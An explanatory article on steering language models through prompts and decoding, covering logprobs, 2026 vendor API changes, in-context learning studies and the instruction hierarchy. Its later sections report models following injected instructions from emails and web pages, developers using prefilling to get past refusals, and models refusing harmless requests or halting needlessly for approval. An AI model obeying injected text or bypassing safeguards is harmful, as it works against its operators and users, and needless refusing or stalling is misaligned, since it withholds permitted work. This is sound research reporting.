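# Steering language models through prompts and decoding, without changing their weights

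## What can be changed when the weights stay fixed

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible word, or part of a word, is to come next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. A developer who wants different behaviour can change the weights by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The developer can also leave the weights fixed and change either the input text or the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into output text.

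People routinely steer language models without changing their weights. A company writes standing instructions for its customer-service chatbot. A programmer includes three solved examples in a prompt to show the format she wants, or generates twenty answers and keeps the best one. These methods are cheap and easy to undo. They are also often the only ones available, because most people who use the strongest models pay for access through an interface and cannot get the weights. How much these methods can change depends on how a model produces text and how much of that process its owner exposes.

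### From a prompt to the next token

The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. A program first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with an ID number. In an example from Raschka (2026), "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. The model takes this list and returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another program converts the logits into probabilities and picks one token, here number 19846, "Berlin". It appends that token to the list and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends.

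The conversion from logits to probabilities uses a function called softmax. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each score becomes a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, A to D:

| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Log-probability |
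|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | −0.50 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | −2.00 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | −3.50 |

The last column holds logprobs. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, so a value near 0 means high confidence.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A's logit is 1 higher than B's, so A is *e* ≈ 2.72 times as likely, and adding 5 to all four logits would change no probability. Adding 1 to B's logit alone would give A and B a probability of 0.44 each and make C and D less likely. Each logprob equals the logit minus a constant shared by all the tokens (2.50 in the table). The logprobs of the whole vocabulary therefore give every difference between logits, but those of the top few tokens give only the differences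 among those tokens.

Decoding is the procedure that picks output tokens from these probabilities. The simplest rule always takes the most likely token, but the choice usually involves chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are likely continuations, "sugary" is not, and a random number determines which word is chosen. With the four tokens above, a random number between 0 and 1 would select A if it fell below 0.61, B between 0.61 and 0.83, C between 0.83 and 0.97, and D otherwise. Ten thousand draws would give roughly 6,100 A's and 300 D's.

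Three percent sounds negligible, but a model draws again at every step. If an answer of 100 tokens offered these same four choices each time, D would turn up at least once in about 95% of answers. And a token, once drawn, becomes part of the input for everything after it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of such steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

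The formula shows what can be changed while the weights stay fixed. A different prompt changes $x$, and therefore the logits at every step. A different decoding rule changes how $y_t$ is chosen from the logits, but not how the model computes them. Developers can also write the first few tokens of the answer and let the model continue from there, which they call prefilling. For example, starting the answer with an opening curly bracket makes it very likely that the rest will be JSON, a structured data format.

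### Levels of access

These interventions need different amounts of access to the model. Each row of the table below includes what the rows above it allow.

| Access | What the user gets | Methods it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box access) | Sends a prompt, reads the answer | Instructions, solved examples and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions); automatic search for better-worded prompts; best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one a scoring function rates highest |
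| Text with logprobs and sampling settings | Also sees probabilities for some tokens and adjusts how the interface picks among them | Making answers more or less random; boosting or banning single tokens; calibration, which corrects a bias towards some answers that exists before the model sees the question |
| Full logits | Sees the score of every token at every step and picks the next one with its own program | Any decoding rule the user can write, including home-made format constraints and rules that mix in a second model's scores |
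| Frozen model with gradients | Runs the weights on its own machines without altering them | Soft prompts; typed prompts found by following gradients; activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs |

The top two rows are less distinct than they look, because a user who sees only text can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. These estimates are poor for rare tokens. With 100 samples, the typical error is about 0.05 on A's probability of 0.61, which is tolerable, but about 0.017 on D's probability of 0.03, which is more than half the value itself. A single request that returned logprobs would give both probabilities.

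Prefilling does not fit the table well. It requires only text, but the interface must let the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and the provider may not allow this.

The bottom row also distinguishes weights that are *unchanged* from weights that are *unavailable*. A language model first replaces each token ID with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of vectors inserted at that point, and these usually match no real words. To find good vectors, a program computes gradients by working backwards through the weights to see how a small change in each input number would change the output, then adjusts the vectors accordingly. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to them. An ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have that access, and a hosted interface that takes only typed text can't accept vectors anyway. A prompt of real tokens found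 with gradients is more portable, since anybody can type it once it exists.

### What the commercial interfaces expose in late 2026

A few years ago, a paying customer of a leading model could expect much of what the second row lists, and the settings are still in the documentation. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, lists a temperature from 0 to 2, which controls how random the choice of token is, and top_p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. Users can also add a bias of −100 to 100 to any token's logit before sampling and request logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI warns on the same page that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

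Reasoning models generate hidden working before the visible answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is above "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so requests to them can still include the three settings at that level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models adds that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so under the same rule no request to either of them can include the three settings.

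OpenAI gives this instruction in a migration checklist, without a reason. Logprobs arguably mean less once a model reasons, because the chance of a given answer is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have produced, while the logprob of the visible answer reflects only the one it did produce. If half of the possible lines of reasoning end in A and half in B, the logprob of the final answer may still be close to 0 whichever one the model follows, and a reader would mistake an even split for near-certainty. This argument does little to explain why temperature should be removed.

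Anthropic withdrew its controls in stages, starting with prefilling. In 2025 it still recommended prefilling as a powerful way to skip introductions, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a character consistent in role-play, though only with extended thinking (its name for reasoning) switched off. Prefilling ended with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The sampling settings followed on April 16. Anthropic's migration guide says that from Opus 4.7, released that day, setting temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits the choice to the k likeliest tokens) to anything except its default returns an error. The same rule reached the mid-priced line with Sonnet 5 in June. In August Anthropic removed the three parameters from its Python library, and in October the small Haiku 5.5 was added to the models that can return errors for sampling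 settings and prefilling. Logprobs were not among the controls withdrawn, since the request format in Anthropic's Ruby library has no field for them.

Anthropic does give a reason for ending prefilling. According to its *Prompting best practices*, models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling no longer need it. For developers who prefilled to force a format, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, a feature that holds the answer to a given schema. It advises those who wanted to skip the preamble to ask for that in the system prompt. Some developers used prefilling to get past unnecessary refusals, and Anthropic says clear prompting should now suffice for this. An opening that gets past an unnecessary refusal may well get past a justified one too. That would be a second motive for ending prefilling, but Anthropic does not mention it there.

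The case for dropping the sampling settings is weaker. In the migration guide, Anthropic recommends guiding behaviour through prompts and points out that a temperature of 0, which many developers had set to get repeatable answers, never guaranteed identical outputs. This is a fair correction of one common use, but it doesn't explain why the others had to end. Reasoning might be the whole explanation at OpenAI, but it can't be at Anthropic, because Opus 4.7 runs without thinking by default and still returns the error.

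Watermarking is another possible reason why some models refuse changes to temperature, top_p and top_k. Anthropic marks Claude's text by choosing each word with a number derived from a secret key and the preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that on several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, text may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes those settings. Models that refuse the changes avoid this problem. But Opus 4.7 came out about four months before Anthropic announced the watermark, and Anthropic does not link the refusal to watermarking in these documents, so this explanation is a guess.

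Customers have continued to lose controls. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists two that are unavailable on that model, released in September 2026: customers can no longer turn thinking off, or force the model to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine) when it would otherwise reply in text. The main remaining control is effort, which governs how much the model thinks, but it is an imprecise substitute. Anthropic found that lowering effort on Opus 5 reduces thinking without reliably shortening the visible answer, and it advises anyone who wants a shorter answer to ask for one.

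Google has also withdrawn some of these settings, though less consistently. A comment in the sample code of Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language page on configuring its Gemini models, lists temperature, top-K, top-P, both repetition penalties and the number of candidate answers as unsupported on the latest general-use models. The same sample still includes a length limit and a list of strings at which the output stops. Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports in a blog post that Gemini 3.6 Flash and the smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the old settings but ignore them. That is arguably worse for a developer than an error, because a program that relies on a low temperature keeps running with no sign that the setting has stopped working. The sample code in Google's *Content generation parameters* still sets a temperature of 0 and a top_k of 20 for Gemini 3.5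 Flash, so what a customer can adjust depends on the exact model.

Google removed logprobs from its newer Gemini models with even less notice. The evidence is developers' reports on the company's forum, which is weaker than documentation, though one report includes the error message. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports requesting five logprobs per token from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro without trouble, until one day the service returned an error stating that the models did not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports getting none from the newer models through either of Google's two interfaces, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

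Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the main exception. What users can access still depends on the software that runs the model. TGI, a server program from Hugging Face, returns logprobs for output tokens if the user turns on one option, and for prompt tokens if the operator started the server with another. It does not normally return the full logits, according to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. But anyone who has the weights and large enough hardware can use different software to read every logit and compute gradients. At the end of 2026, the methods in the lower rows of the table are therefore available mostly to people who work with open-weight models and to the companies that own the closed ones. Customers of the leading closed models can still write prompts, search for better ones and choose among finished answers.

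## Instructions, examples and worked reasoning in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task that the prompt demonstrates, without any change to its weights. Two or three solved examples are often enough to make a model translate, classify or answer in a set format. The model computes each token from all the text before it, but that doesn't explain why so few examples are often enough.

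### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers which task the prompt poses. Documents in the training data tend to keep to one subject and one form. A short online biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out from the opening what sort of text it is continuing, and they argue that it does the same with a prompt. In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, was given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was", and it gave the highest probability to "Polish".

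If the possible tasks formed a list, the idea would be

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The model averages the predictions it would make for each task, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that task. Suppose the only candidates are "give the nationality" and "give the occupation", with starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and each example is ten times as likely if the task is nationality. The odds on nationality start at 1:4, then rise to 10:4 after the Einstein example and 100:4 after the Gandhi example. The probability of nationality is now 0.96, so the model gives "Polish" a higher probability than "physicist".

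Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial language whose documents come from hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each one. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one contains a factor $e^{n r}$, where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r* settles at a negative number, this relative weight shrinks exponentially. The proof is hard because prompts contain jumps that ordinary text doesn't, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a list of biographical examples. The result holds when each example provides more information about the task than these jumps obscure. It also assumes that the training data contained the task.

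Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted the same idea to real models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, up to 128 yes-or-no questions with the answers that, say, a narcissist would give, and measured the probability that its next answer would match. In logarithms, multiplying odds becomes adding evidence:

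$$\log \text{odds after the examples} = \log \text{odds before} + \log \text{likelihood ratio of the examples}$$

The measured probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, which is the S-shaped curve that accumulating evidence in this way produces. Each further example added less than the one before, so assuming a constant tenfold gain overestimates the effect of long prompts. The researchers also varied the strength of activation steering. For strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula therefore predicts behaviour very well, but it may not describe the computation behind it.

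### What the examples have to get right

If examples mainly identify a task, their answers may not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on up to 26 datasets with six language models, each run in two ways. They put 16 solved examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The examples helped mostly by showing the kind of input, the range of answers and the format.

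Several replies narrowed this finding. Yoo and colleagues, in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), found that how much correct labels helped depended on the set-up, including the template's wordiness and the model's size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a Google-led team found that size had a large effect. When the team reversed every label in the examples, small models answered much as before, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it was following the reversed labels.

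Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, objected that Min and colleagues had looked only at whether the top answer was right. Kossen and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label instead, and found that random labels nearly always lowered it where examples had helped. For Llama-2-70B on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the average log-probability fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the correct label fell by about 40%. They also built a task that no training data could have contained, identifying which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, and the models did better than chance. This is evidence against the view that a prompt only selects among tasks from training, although the general idea of telling two writers apart is surely familiar to a language model. When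 the examples' labels contradicted preferences from training, performance levelled off before the models fully complied. Examples nearer the question also had more influence.

Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a much more drastic failure when every example has the same label. Liu gave six base models (not yet trained to follow instructions) eight examples labelled "cat", followed by descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight to 0% with all eight. When Liu drew the labels from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

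Liu considers the nonsense result inconsistent with the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. That doesn't clearly follow, since eight examples that end in made-up words are good evidence that the ninth will too, whatever rule connects the words to the animals. Liu's measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B showed that the correct answer was readable from the middle layers almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels, and that later layers overrode it. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the collapse may be milder in today's leading models. A developer still loses nothing by including at least one example of every label.

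Even correct and varied examples can reduce accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with 32 film-review examples and rewrote some of them with negations, updating the labels to match. "I can say … this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say …", labelled negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes below what the same model achieved with no examples. The drop was larger for smaller models and harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reversal as part of the rule and applies it where it shouldn't. Examples should therefore resemble the inputs the model will receive.

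### One task, six prompts

Writing prompts by hand is called prompt engineering, which OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes as "a mix of art and science". Most of it uses a few patterns, which can be illustrated with an invented task in which an online shop sorts customer messages into "refund", "replacement" and "delivery". One customer writes: "The lamp came on Tuesday as promised, but the shade is cracked. Please don't just send my money back, I need a lamp." The right label for this message is "replacement".

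| Pattern | Text in the prompt, besides the message | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "What does this customer want?" | Leaves the form open: a sentence, a summary or a draft reply would all fit |
| Direct instruction | "Classify the message as refund, replacement or delivery. Answer with one word." | Names the task and the permitted answers |
| Few-shot examples | The instruction, plus one solved message for each label | Adds a format to copy and shows where the shop draws the line between labels |
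| Step-by-step reasoning | "First write down what went wrong and what the customer asks for. Then give the label." | Puts the relevant facts into the text before the model chooses a label |
| Assigned role | The instruction, plus "You are an experienced customer-service agent." | Makes some vocabulary and tone likelier; adds nothing about the three labels |
| What to avoid | The instruction, plus "Do not choose refund just because a message mentions money." | Targets one known mistake and leaves the others alone |

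Step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, works because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. Once the model has written "wants a lamp, does not want money", it computes the label's probability from those words as well as from the original message. The answer is longer, and the developer has to drop "Answer with one word", which would contradict the request for reasoning. If the model writes down a wrong fact, the label will probably reflect the mistake.

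The role makes sense in Bayesian terms, since customer-service agents write differently from poets. But the difference is mostly in style, so the role would help much more with drafting a reply to the customer than with choosing the label. The line about money shows the weakness of saying what to avoid. It blocks a mistake the developer has already seen, and a model might overapply it to a customer who mentions money because she wants a refund.

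### Turning a base model into an assistant

Some of the clearest evidence of what a prompt can do comes from base models. A base model may continue a question with more questions, because documents sometimes continue that way. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave Anthropic's base models a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It became known as the HHH prompt. Two of the researchers wrote it without much care, before they had any tests to optimise it for.

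The researchers tried the prompt on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and it improved results on their tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness more as size increased. The prompt made small models worse at other tasks, such as coding, but large models did about as well with it as without it. No conversation in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the conversations were evidence of what sort of character was speaking, and that sort of character would be likely to refuse such requests.

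Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limitations. For example, a model that imitates an honest-seeming assistant may imply that it can book a flight because the assistants in its training data could. Honesty requires the model to know its own abilities. They also trained the prompt's effect into the weights by fine-tuning a model to match the probabilities it gave with the prompt present.

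Lin and colleagues got similar behaviour from a much shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), uses a general description of the assistant and three fixed examples, rewritten in the style people like in a chatbot. Each example answer welcomes the question, lists its points and ends with a summary. One example deals with a morally sensitive request. In their own tests, base models with this prompt performed nearly as well as versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and good responses.

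*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) then ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard test in which a judge model scores a first answer and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

| Model | Base + URIAL: first answer | Base + URIAL: follow-up | Tuned: first answer | Tuned: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
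| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original work, did slightly better on first answers with URIAL than after tuning. The newer models did much worse with URIAL than after tuning, especially on follow-ups. None of URIAL's examples contains a follow-up, which probably explains part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

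Decoding also contributed to URIAL's success. With URIAL's decoding settings, which included a temperature of 0, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt. The content of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with six examples, but only 2.13 when Zhao and colleagues paired each answer with the next question. A model that writes whole replies apparently copies the irrelevance of the example answers, whereas a classifier can ignore wrong labels because it has only a few answers to choose from.

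### Politeness, roles, formats and other details

Few of the small tricks in prompting advice hold up under repeated testing. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hard science questions 100 times for each version of a prompt. In GPT-4o, changing "I order you to answer" to "Please answer" raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but the effects cancelled out over the whole set. A test on only five questions could therefore suggest either that politeness helps or that it hurts. Removing the instruction about answer format, by contrast, did lower scores.

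The same group at the Wharton School tested more tricks in later reports that year. Threatening the model or offering it a tip made no overall difference to accuracy, and telling it to act as an expert didn't reliably improve its answers to factual questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some older models moderately, but added little for models that already reason before they answer.

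In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing a prompt's formatting without changing its meaning could cause large swings in accuracy. Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that part of this sensitivity comes from the scoring, because a rigid matching rule can mark a correct answer wrong when the model words it unexpectedly.

The same reasoning prompt can help one model and hurt another of similar size. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, tested small open-weight models on 120 maths questions, comparing ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a request for very terse steps. The terse version raised the number of correct answers from 83 to 98 for Phi-4 Mini Reasoning but lowered it from 88 to 56 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

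Phi's improvement may owe less to better reasoning than it seems. On 60 of these questions, Zhang and Zhang compared full reasoning with a request for at most three short lines, under a limit of 2,048 tokens. Phi went from 28 correct to 40, but the whole net gain came from questions on which the full reasoning had hit the token limit before finishing. Phi's responses also didn't keep to three short lines. On a further 60 questions they typically ran to more than 900 tokens, while Qwen's ran to about four. The scoring program could also count a number from the middle of Phi's reasoning as its answer. On those further questions, automatic scores rose from 37 to 45, but when one of the researchers checked which responses stated a correct final answer, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

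*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared prompting techniques on six datasets. Instructions alone averaged 74.5%. Adding 200 fixed examples gave 77.8%, and adding only the five examples most similar to each question, from a pool of 300, gave 78.3%. Instructions rewritten by a program averaged about 74%. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the leading configurations.

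This result is easy to overinterpret because the significance test compared only the best configuration on each dataset with the runner-up, which could be the same technique with fewer examples. In elementary maths, the best configuration scored 66.0% and the runner-up 65.5%, and both used retrieved examples. Instructions alone scored 54.5%, more than 11 points below the best, but the test did not cover that difference. It would be fairer to conclude that good examples help on some tasks and that no technique is best on all of them. The only model in the study was GPT-4o-mini, which is old by now.

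### What vendors advise in late 2026

OpenAI's recent advice favours shorter prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model find a way there. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding tests. OpenAI calls these ranges directional, and the tests are unpublished. The guide suggests removing one group of instructions or examples at a time and rerunning the tests. It also recommends replacing vague labels such as "friendly" with concrete choices, such as when to acknowledge a customer's problem. OpenAI considers it unnecessary to ask the model to "think harder" in pro mode, which spends more computation on each request.

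The guide to GPT-6 lists more instructions that the model needs. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra tends to stop and ask questions where users expect it to carry on, so it suggests telling the model to infer the scope of the task, do all the reversible work first and seek approval only once there is a result to review. The model also often uses tables and repeats phrases, so OpenAI supplies a prompt that asks for plain paragraphs and bans words such as "delve". Developers may also need to tell the model to delegate more work to other agents and to run fewer tests on small coding changes.

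Some of this reverses the advice for the previous model. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent, and told developers to define which actions required confirmation, but already warned that repeating phrases such as "ask first" could produce needless requests for approval. Keeping several such lines, written to restrain GPT-5.6, would probably worsen GPT-6 Astra's tendency to stop.

Astra's greater sensitivity to instructions can also cause problems when a coding agent reads standing instructions from several files, because an unclear or forgotten line in one of them can make the agent halt. OpenAI recommends auditing these files and stating that the user's instructions take priority over them. It also suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the line whenever such an instruction makes it pause. The developer can then delete that line and rerun the task to see whether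 it was the cause.

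## System prompts and conflicting instructions

A company that builds a product on a language model intends its system prompt to take priority over the user's requests. Most requests don't conflict with the system prompt, but some do, even when no one is attacking the system. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that requires every answer in JSON and a user who asks for plain text.

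### One stream of tokens

A developer sends the system prompt and the user's message to the interface as separate items, each labelled with its source. The model has only one input, a list of tokens, so a program joins the items. Starting with the system prompt, it puts each item between an opening marker, which shows whose turn it is, and a closing marker. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The markers are tokens like all the others.

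An operating system uses separate code to check a user's permissions before opening a file, but a standard language model has no such check to enforce its system prompt. The same weights process the system prompt and the user's message, and the markers that separate them affect the answer only because the model learned in training what usually follows each marker. Some models learned very little about these markers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *IHEval* that some models did not support system messages at all, while others did not distinguish them from user messages.

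The authority of a system prompt is therefore a matter of degree. In an invented example, the system prompt is "Only respond in English" and the user asks for French. The user's request raises the logit of a French first word by 3 relative to an English one, and the system prompt lowers it by 2. If the two logits were equal to begin with, the French word's is now 1 higher, which gives it a probability of 73%. Training that increased the system prompt's effect from 2 to 8 would reduce this to 0.7%, though no finite effect would reduce it to zero.

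### Training the ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train a model to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over the output of tools such as search engines. They generated two kinds of training examples for this.

In the first kind of training example, the instructions are compatible. For example, the researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into three instructions ("write a poem", "use Spanish", "use 20 lines") and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to answer as it would have answered the original request. In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Both kinds are necessary because a model trained only on conflicts might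 learn to ignore users.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way. The model became better at resisting attacks, including types it hadn't been trained on, but it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Yang and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers instead. One answer in each pair follows the higher-ranked instruction and the other follows the instruction it should have overruled. The main part of the quantity that training reduces is

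$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_w - s_l}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s_w$ is the average log-probability per token of the obedient answer, $s_l$ is that of the disobedient one, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the scale. With $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0.85 when the disobedient answer scores slightly higher, at $s_l = -0.9$ and $s_w = -1.2$. If training changes these to $s_l = -1.8$ and $s_w = -0.8$, the loss drops to 0.31. Averaging per token keeps a long answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens.

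Yang and colleagues also built a version that needs no training. It splits the prompt into single instructions, uses a second model to find contradictions, and has a logic solver choose which instructions to keep. The solver gives each instruction a weight based on its rank. If a system instruction had a weight of 10,000 and each user instruction 100, the solver would keep the system instruction even if it contradicted fifty user instructions. The solver applies this ranking strictly, which training does not guarantee, but the result still depends on the model following the selected instructions. The extra programs also slow every answer, which is why Yang and colleagues trained the behaviour into the model's weights as well.

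### How often the system prompt wins

Early tests found that models often failed to follow the system message when it conflicted with the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints. For example, the system message might ask for at least 10 sentences and the user for fewer than 5. Other pairs concerned language, capital letters, word count and keywords. Swapping which constraint went in the system message gave 1,200 prompts, and a program could check every answer.

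The six models, all from around 2024, satisfied a single constraint 75–91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system message and the user's message conflicted, the models followed the system message in 9.6% to 45.8% of answers, averaged over several versions of the prompts. A model choosing between the two constraints at random would follow the system message about half the time, so rates near 10% suggest a preference for the user's constraint, although some answers satisfied neither. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped most models, but the best result was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the shorter prompts. GPT-4o did slightly worse on average than GPT-4o mini, despite being larger. The models rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted.

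Some of these answers are defensible. An operator who asks for at least 10 sentences may only be setting a default, and may be happy for a user to get a shorter answer on request. Geng and colleagues counted the shorter answer as a failure. But if a model doesn't reliably follow the operator's length instruction, it's unclear whether the operator can rely on it to follow anything else in the system prompt.

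*IHEval* covers more kinds of conflict, with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, for instance, the system message tells the model to extract verbs from the user's text, and the user asks for a translation. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in three conditions: all instructions merged into one message, compatible instructions at separate levels, and conflicting instructions at separate levels. These are the average scores for six of the models:

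| Model | One message | Separate, compatible | Separate, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B scored highest of the six models when it received everything in one message and lowest when instructions conflicted, so being good at following instructions evidently doesn't make a model good at ranking them. Its score also fell by more than 13 points when the instructions were separated but still agreed.

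Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did best because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy. The results for single tasks fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored 91.2 and 96.7 on two tasks in which a user tries to trick a password system, but only 49.5 when the user's formatting request contradicted the system prompt. OpenAI's published work on the hierarchy had concentrated on security, and the training doesn't seem to have generalized very far beyond it.

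Leading models have since improved a great deal. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations and ran each scenario five times. In the 499 conflicts between system and user instructions, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% at medium reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.5%. These were the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test, and both companies have released several since. On the same conflicts, GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.2%, so an easier test does not explain the improvement within each company's line.

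A model can also mistake text from untrusted sources, such as emails and web pages, for instructions. In the part of the benchmark that tests this, average compliance was only 69.6%.

Models followed some system prompt rules much more reliably than others. They stayed on a permitted topic 97.1% of the time and obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time. When the system prompt banned every tool and the user asked for something that required one, they obeyed the ban only 53.2% of the time. They also followed rules slightly less often when the conflict was indirect (83.1%) than when it was direct (85.8%). For example, if the system prompt forbids the word "example", a user creates a direct conflict by asking the model to say it, and an indirect one by asking what "e.g." means and requesting a couple of examples.

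McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the system prompt stated its rule. They compared a plain rule, a version that added clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override it, and a third that also prescribed the exact refusal.

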